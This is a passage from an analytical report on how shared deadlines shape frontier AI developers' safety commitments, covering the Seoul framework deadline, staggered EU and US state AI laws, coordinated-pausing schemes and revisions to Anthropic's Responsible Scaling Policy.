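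This suggests that incentives were also a problem, with two possible explanations. Developers may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may have thought that models slightly beyond GPT-4 posed too little danger to justify even a joint pause, as in the low-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Neither explanation is certain, because a developer that wanted a pause might have kept quiet if it expected a refusal or feared that investors would take the offer as a sign of weakness.

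The institute's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of autumn 2025, set no date. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It has attracted more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by June 2026, but none of those companies' leaders had.

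### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments named 16 companies that had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes statements from most of them. The companies had almost nine months to produce a safety framework, and those that already had one needed only to keep it up to date.

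The companies' main commitment with a deadline was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. According to the full text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they had to define thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and describe how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

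The deadline was originally a summit whose date had not been set. It became 10 February 2025, when the summit opened in Paris. The UK government added more companies to its official list on 7 February, according to the update history of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). There were 20 companies in all by March, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

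The table shows when each company first published its safety framework. The dates come mainly from company documents and METR's lists, and the year for Naver comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The last column gives each framework's score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the version then in force.

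| Company | First published | Relative to 10 February 2025 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | before | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | before | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | before | 20% |
| Naver | 2024 | before | 10% |
| Magic | 2024 | before | 11% |
| Meta | February 2025 | within two weeks | 21% |
| G42 | February 2025 | within two weeks | 24% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | within two weeks | 8% |
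| Microsoft | February 2025 | within two weeks | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | within two weeks | 18% |
| xAI | 10 February 2025, as a draft | within two weeks | 16% |
| Nvidia | by March 2025 | probably after | 16% |
| IBM, Samsung | related documents by March 2025 | disputed | not scored |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | nothing by late 2025 | missed | not scored |

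The entry for Nvidia is uncertain. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already included xAI's draft of 10 February but still listed Nvidia among the companies that had not published. METR may have been slow to find Nvidia's document.

Half of the 12 frameworks appeared within two weeks of the deadline. No signatory is known to have published one between the last of the 2024 frameworks and February 2025. The shared date clearly influenced when companies published. It is harder to tell whether it also led some companies to publish frameworks they otherwise never would have. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed the commitments nor published frameworks, which is consistent with such an effect, but companies willing to publish were probably also more willing to sign.

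Independent trackers disagreed about how many companies had kept the promise. By METR's list, ten of the original 16 had published a framework by the deadline, counting xAI's draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced on 19 February that ten of the 16 had fallen short. It required companies to fulfil every component of the commitment, and judged that Meta and xAI, among others, had not. It gave no company a grade above B−. The Seoul text named nobody to decide what counted as a framework, so each tracker applied its own test.

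### What became of the late companies

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, met the date with a document that applied to none of its existing models. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered only "future models not currently in development", and the company said it would update it within three months. It missed that deadline, which fell on 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from The Midas Project's findings. The finished version is dated 20 August.

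In July, xAI had released a new model, Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded thresholds in the February draft, and the August version omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI replaced the August version with a new framework at the end of December 2025, just before a Californian law requiring such documents took effect, and revised that framework in June 2026.

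IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed both documents separately from the 12 frameworks for severe risks. Neither company was training models at the frontier, and the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The two companies have some excuse, because the commitments don't specify what a signatory without such a model had to publish.

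Six signatories, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), were still missing from METR's list at the end of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to publish, which matches METR's count if IBM and Samsung are included.

By June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies give a framework to regulators, so it may have one that isn't public. Zhipu's chief executive signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would demand much more of the company than publishing a framework.

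The only recorded penalties for missing the deadline are poor grades and bad publicity. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the 2026 survey from the graders at the Future of Life Institute, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Documents of uneven substance

Critics can object that the shared date produced documents but little safety policy. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave more credit for firm, detailed commitments than for phrases such as "may consider". The median score was 18 per cent. None of the 12 got even a quarter of the marks for defining how much risk the company would accept, although the Seoul commitments included defining intolerable risk.

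METR had found similar gaps in March 2025. Nine of the frameworks defined capabilities that would require new safeguards, while those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. Only seven set conditions for halting development.

The deadline does not seem to have caused the weakness. The five frameworks from before 2025 average 22 per cent and the six from February 2025 average 17.5 per cent, but the whole difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other three early frameworks average only 14 per cent. These figures are rough, because several companies had revised their frameworks before Stelling and colleagues scored them, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's, the highest-scoring of the February group.

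A defender of the deadline can reply that most of the companies published as promised. Low scores are also a poor measure of whether they kept their word, because Stelling and colleagues chose deliberately ambitious criteria, and nobody promised in Seoul to match the nuclear industry. This reply is right about companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which published on time and covered most of the required subjects. It is weaker for companies that left out contents the Seoul text specifically required. However, a missing capability threshold is not automatically a breach, because the text also allowed companies to base thresholds on estimated risk or on the setting in which a model is used.

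The shared date did make the documents easy to compare. By the end of March 2025, METR could compare 12 companies and show which elements each had omitted. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A company can therefore copy much of what it needs to improve from its rivals.

The comparison goes out of date quickly because a publication deadline doesn't limit how companies later revise their frameworks. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. METR's *Published company policies* lists seven further versions of Anthropic's framework between October 2024 and May 2026.

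### Why the date suited publishing

Publishing a framework costs far less than stopping a training run, and a company that does it alone loses little. Suppose it costs a company 1 unit in staff time and legal exposure. A company that does not publish suffers bad publicity, which costs it 3 units if most of the others have published and 0.5 if few have. If p is the probability that most others will publish, publishing is the better choice when

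3p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1,

which simplifies to p > 0.2. The required belief is 20 per cent, compared with two thirds in the pause game. Signatories could easily be that confident, because five companies had published well before the deadline and all the promises were common knowledge. On these figures, a company that misjudged the others would be only half a unit worse off than if it had not published.

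Publishing a framework early carried little risk. Anthropic published its framework 17 months before the deadline and remained one of the leading developers. If it had stopped pretraining that early, it would probably have fallen far behind. The companies that missed the deadline also did little damage to those that met it. Mistral's failure to publish did not make Microsoft's framework less useful to Microsoft. During a pause, however, a developer that keeps training can take customers from those that have stopped.

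Noncompliance could be detected almost immediately, since anyone could check a company's website on 10 February for a framework. The Midas Project took nine days to announce grades for all the original signatories. It could not have done the same for a pause in pretraining, which is much harder to observe.

Of the five frontier developers named at the start, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published by the deadline, and so had xAI if a draft counts. These are the companies that matter most for a pause, but publishing on time is very little evidence that they would stop training on a shared date. A company could do very little and still appear on the list, as xAI did with its draft.

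The Seoul commitments also included a demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not keep below its thresholds. The promise had no date, and each company would decide for itself when it applied. By June 2026, all five companies had published frameworks, but all except xAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and is not neutral, though a panel of outside experts assigned the grades in its index.

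Negotiators could still use visible steps with set dates to support a pause that is otherwise hard to see. They could require each developer to publish a list of its large data centres by 1 February and admit inspectors by 15 February, with the pause in pretraining to begin on 1 March only if every developer had done both. A developer that missed either deadline would reveal its reluctance before any of the others had paused.

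## Staggered legal deadlines in the European Union and the United States

Nobody could fine a company for missing the Seoul deadline. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since turned much of what the companies promised there into legal duties with penalties. The laws start at different times, and for a developer whose models are available in all four places, the last starting date is in January 2028. None of the laws requires developers to stop training on a shared date, but they offer useful evidence about a joint pause because they show how the same few companies respond to binding deadlines that lawmakers can move.

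### The dates

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* defines these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ computing operations to train. The threshold in California's and New York's laws is 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times higher. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

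| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | duties on general-purpose models released in the EU from this date on |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | published safety frameworks, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | the European Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | similar duties to California's, plus registration, with incident reports within 72 hours |
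| 1 January 2027 | Illinois' SB 315 | disclosure statements to the state, protection for whistleblowers |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | the general-purpose duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois' SB 315 | published safety frameworks, yearly independent audits |

Under the Illinois bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, both the audits and the duty to publish a framework start in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it the same way in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions only the audits for 2028.

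In July 2026, the EU postponed deadlines for duties that apply to high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses, such as software that selects job applicants or controls medical devices. The table does not include these deadlines. A frontier developer that sells such a product has the duties too, but training and selling a general-purpose model does not in itself create them.

The American penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developers the law classes as large. New York can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations. European fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer could win most of the market by being the only one to race, fines on the American scale would do very little to deter it.

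### Publishing first and checking later

These laws stagger their deadlines by duty, by the age of the model and by jurisdiction. Some duties start before others. California has required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026, but the first compulsory audits start two years later, in Illinois. The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. In the European Union, the duties for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

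This order gives developers a reason to publish on time but postpone expensive internal changes until somebody can check them. Whether any developer has done this is unknown, partly because no audits that would reveal it have taken place.

SB 53 gives some voluntary promises legal force. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework. If the framework says that the developer will stop training when a model passes a danger threshold, continuing would break state law. But the developer can remove that promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

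The reporting duties also give developers little information about each other. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, or to New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Both states keep the reports confidential and publish only yearly summaries without company names. Regulators would therefore learn of a serious accident within a few days, but the companies that would have to respond by pausing could wait much longer. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, so rivals might not learn of a January 2027 incident for a year, and even then they would not learn whose model was involved.

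### Releasing before a cut-off

The EU staggers its compliance deadlines by a model's release date. A general-purpose model released on 1 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one released on 3 August had to comply immediately. Developers might replace a frontier model within two years, so one released just before the cut-off might never have to comply.

This gives developers a reason to hurry, as the nuclear powers hurried before their pause in testing began in 1958. Suppose complying would make a developer lose 3 units of value over a model's life, and each week it brings a release forward would make it lose 1 unit through skipped tests and unfinished work. The developer would then gain by taking any release planned for less than three weeks after the cut-off and moving it to just before. If it saves time by skipping safety tests, the deadline makes that release more dangerous.

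There is little sign that developers rushed to release models before the cut-off in 2025 to avoid the duties. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both within a week after the cut-off. The models may not have been ready earlier, but if the two companies had strongly wanted to avoid the duties, they would probably have tried to release them a few days sooner. The exemption was of little value to them because they would need to comply for their next models anyway, and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

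Updates to older models also complicate the deadlines. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a developer has until August 2027 to comply if it released both the original model and the modified version before the cut-off, but must comply from the start if it released both afterwards. Neither rule covers a model released in June 2025 and modified that September. If the original keeps its exemption, the developer has a reason to keep updating it instead of releasing a new model.

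California avoids part of this problem by requiring a report for every new model and every "substantially modified version" of an existing one. But a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so it has some control over when the duty applies. New York's registration rule has no exemption for older models. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

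### Building to the strictest rule or waiting for the last one

A developer subject to different rules in different places can run a separate compliance process for each, or a single process that satisfies them all by meeting the shortest deadline everywhere. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that New York's reporting window is much shorter than California's and that Illinois adds audits. A developer that reports every incident to both New York and California within 72 hours can satisfy both states' reporting rules with one procedure.

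The earliest law can matter more for written documents. The definitions in the New York and California laws are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two. A framework written for California in January 2026 should therefore need only limited changes for New York a year later. One difference is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" each one.

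Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws have created "a de facto national compliance standard". According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover practically every major developer because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. These are lawyers' predictions about how companies will behave. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any company already applies New York's shorter reporting deadline in California.

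There is better evidence that the first state deadline affected when developers published. In the last two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it and xAI published its replacement framework. For xAI, the legal deadline seems to have worked better than its self-imposed one, which it missed in May 2025.

A developer might do better to delay preparing for the audits. Suppose preparing now costs 1 unit and preparing in a hurry at the end of 2027 costs 1.5. If Congress overrides the requirement before then, a developer that waited spends nothing. If the probability of an override is q, waiting costs 1.5(1 − q) on average, which is less than 1 when q is above one third. Waiting can therefore make sense even for a developer that thinks the requirement will probably survive.

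Some of the delay was deliberate. MultiState notes that the 2028 date gives people who work on AI safety about a year and a half to develop the auditing skills the law requires. But if all the large developers wait until late 2027 to hire auditors, they may not find enough.

Companies that become large later also get later deadlines. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A young company can train a very capable model before its revenue reaches $500 million, so the heaviest duties may apply to it last. This is a minor gap in a disclosure law, but in a law on pauses it would let a new competitor keep training while the established companies stopped.

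### Who signed the European code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties began.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* set no deadline for signing the code of practice but asked existing developers to sign before 1 August, so that officials would know who intended to follow it when the duties started the next day. Developers that did not sign would have to show their compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

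Within days of publication, Mistral and OpenAI announced they would sign. Meta refused on 18 July. Anthropic said on 21 July that it would sign, and Google followed on 30 July. On 31 July, xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts harmed innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The European Commission says xAI must therefore show by other means that it complies with the remaining duties.

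On 1 August, the Commission named the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had still not signed as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

At least one later signatory, Google, referred to earlier ones. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Google announced it would join other companies, including American developers of AI models. Google did not say in the announcement that it would have refused to sign if the others had refused. In the part of its statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI discusses only the content of the rules.

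This is weak evidence that companies wait for each other. Google and xAI decided in the last two days before the date the Commission had requested, so both could have been responding to that date rather than to their rivals. Signing also gives a company more legal certainty, whatever the others do. Three of the five leading developers announced their decisions after Meta had refused, and all three signed at least part of the code, so they cannot have made signing conditional on everyone's participation, as a developer would in the first version of the pause game.

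The Commission's request still helped bring the companies' decisions closer together in time. A company could wait until the end of July to see the finished text and its rivals' choices, but waiting longer would have left it off the first public list of signatories. Signing added few obligations, however, because the code mostly describes how to meet duties the companies would have anyway.

### The European dates that moved

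In early July 2025, while the code was still unfinished, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main duties by two years for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Simmons & Simmons argued that the EU had changed laws urgently before, but that time was running out to do so for general-purpose models.

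The general-purpose duties began on time, but the high-risk duties were delayed. On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after ruling out a delay, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A major reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

The Commission had proposed a trigger with a common date as a backstop. The high-risk duties would start a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Lawmakers removed the trigger and kept the dates, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls "a fixed timeline". Companies no longer have to guess when the standards will be ready, but the duties could now start before the standards exist.

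The final law moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems built into products such as machinery or medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026 as planned. National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe.

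Negotiators reached a political agreement on the change on 7 May 2026, the Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says publication came "at the very last minute". While the outcome was uncertain, the compliance website Agent Liability EU advised firms to keep working and maintain plans for both August 2026 and December 2027.

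The postponement also let more products avoid the rules. According to *Article 111*, a guide to that part of the Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin need to comply only if their designs later change significantly. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The 16-month delay also moved this cut-off, so a company that releases a hiring system in November 2027 may never have to comply with these duties. Older general-purpose models get extra time rather than an exemption, and must comply by August 2027.

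### Whether a movable date still coordinates anyone

A legal deadline is close to common knowledge because every company reads the same law. If lawmakers move it early and publicly, every company can plan around the new date. Problems arise when a company knows the official date but does not know whether the others still expect it to hold.

Suppose a law set a common date for a pause in training, and each developer had to be at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals would stop before it would stop too. A developer that is 90 per cent sure its rivals would obey the date if it stayed in place, and expects them to keep training if it moved, would have to be at least 74 per cent sure that the date will not move. In the spring of 2026, few companies could have been that sure that the high-risk deadline would stay in place.

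Uncertainty about the deadline did less harm to the high-risk duties than it would do to a pause. A company that prepares its documents early wastes some money if the deadline moves, but it does not fall behind its competitors. But the delay rewarded companies that had waited, which gives companies a reason to start late again before December 2027. If many are unprepared, lawmakers will come under pressure to grant another delay, so expecting a delay could help cause one. This effect is plausible, but nobody can test it until the new date is closer.

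American dates have moved as well. The original RAISE Act became law in 2025 and was to take effect on the ninetieth day afterward, no later than the end of March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that moved the date to 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California postponed its separate AI Transparency Act, originally due in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

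New York's delay has probably damaged the credibility of its date less than the European delay did, because the state chose a fixed day nine months ahead and visibly prepared for it. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws a week later.

The European duties on general-purpose models show that regulators can keep a deadline despite a campaign against it. Companies asked for a delay in July 2025, the Commission refused, and most leading developers signed the code within four weeks. It helped that they had a finished document to sign. By contrast, companies selling high-risk systems lacked the standards they needed, so they could argue that they could not comply on time. For a pause in training, the equivalent would be to settle well before the starting date what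 counts as training and who will inspect the data centres.

### Phased dates or one federal date

Phasing in legal duties gives regulators time to write standards and learn from the duties that take effect first. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it and review each year whether its definitions still cover the most advanced developers. Illinois' auditors can use these summaries and reviews before audits become compulsory in 2028. States can also learn from each other, as when Illinois added the independent audits that campaigners had failed to get into the California and New York laws. The Illinois legislature approved the bill 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

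Phased deadlines delay oversight, so an audit in 2028 would come too late to prevent harm from a dangerous model released in 2026. Lawmakers could start audits sooner with less developed standards, but the first audits would then reveal less.

Supporters of a federal law want one standard across the country. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

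The argument about small businesses is weak against these laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those companies can afford to meet both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. The case for a common rule is stronger where states make incompatible demands, because no single process can satisfy them all.

Attempts to override state laws began before any of the three took effect. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the pressure may have influenced Colorado. The state replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026,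 before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the override. One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Earlier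 in the year, Utah's senate had dropped Fiefia's bill on frontier developers after the White House called it "unfixable".

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If "new" means passed after the federal law, states have a reason to legislate before Congress does, much as the EU's cut-off gives developers a reason to release early.

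After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan announced a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a federal law.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told the same panel as Fiefia that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Such a federal minimum would give all developers one starting date for the basic duties, but stricter states could keep their own dates for any further duties. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are stricter. New York's 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but it is less obvious whether Illinois' yearly independent audit is stricter than a narrower federal audit twice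 a year.

A single federal date would be more useful for a pause in training than for the present duties, because a developer loses far more by stopping before its rivals than by publishing before them. Developers outside the United States would still need a matching date.

The state laws already allow for federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says Illinois also accepts compliance with equivalent federal standards. Congress had not overridden these laws by early December 2026, so the New York and Illinois dates of 1 January 2027 were very likely to hold. The new Congress will have a year to act before the Illinois audits begin.

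## Promises to stop on a warning sign, and the separate pauses of summer 2026

Lawmakers can set a deadline years ahead, but nobody knows in advance when a model will become dangerous. A promise to stop on a warning sign lets developers keep working until there is a reason to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written policies on what they will do when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and all three have made some of their promises depend on what rivals do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately paused some of their work after incidents involving their own models.

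### A scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance, designed a joint trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
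3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step turns one company's precaution into a joint pause, and the problems of the email game can arise here unless everyone receives the same dated notice. The fifth step can split the group again if each developer restarts when its own precautions are ready. The fastest will then restart before the others, as some of the bird-flu laboratories did in 2013.

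Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. They conclude that it is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The other weaknesses in the table follow from the models and cases already discussed.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | public pressure | a company can decide to put up with the pressure |
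| Agreement | they have promised each other to pause under certain conditions | antitrust law, and breaches that are hard to see |
| Shared auditor | one auditor tests everyone's models, and all agree to pause if any model fails | every company must trust the auditor and give it access |
| Law | the law requires them to test and pause | slow to pass, and limited to one jurisdiction |

Who sees the test results first also matters. Suppose only the developer knows that its model has failed. If it says nothing, everyone keeps racing and it earns 2, using the payoffs from the first pause game. Reporting the failure and pausing earns it 4 if all the others pause too, and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that they all pause, reporting is better only when 4p > 2, or p > 1/2. This threshold is lower than the usual two thirds because a developer that hides the result does not get to race alone.

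In the prisoner's dilemma version, a developer has no reason to report a failure, because its rivals would do better to keep racing. A developer might also report a failure and then secretly continue while its rivals stop. A shared auditor would help with both problems, because the developer could not hide the result and its rivals would not have to take its word for it. The auditor would still have to find out whether each developer had stopped.

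### Anthropic's original pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below.

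Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests so that they would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. With that margin, a model that only just avoided a warning at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5.

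If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked for a false alarm. If it was one, they would write better tests and continue training. Otherwise, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

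This is most of Alaga and Schuett's scheme applied to a single company, without the step in which rivals stop too. Anthropic promised to tell other laboratories about some test results and security threats once its models reached the next safety level, but they had not promised to do anything in response.

Anthropic's pledge hardly depended on what its rivals did. The company wrote that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

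Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version still promised that "we will pause training" if a new model matched one whose required security was not yet in place. But Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

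The difficulty is that every developer can reason this way. Suppose each of five companies adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe if it drops its safeguards. If all five do so, each can say it is only raising the risk from 8 per cent to 10, even though together they have raised it from zero to 10.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general pledge and explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

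| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | match or exceed their safety, and delay development and deployment until it can |
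| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

A model counts as highly capable if it could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The appendix contains no commitment to delay weaker models, or to delay at all in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a joint pause would be most useful.

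The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers any lead over two months significant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, the promise lapses after four months of delay, whether or not Anthropic has solved the safety problem. The length of the pause therefore depends on how fast the rivals work, and they may not know that it has begun.

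Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, point out that Anthropic previously planned strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it plans more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change worried them at first, because a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that publishing a report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

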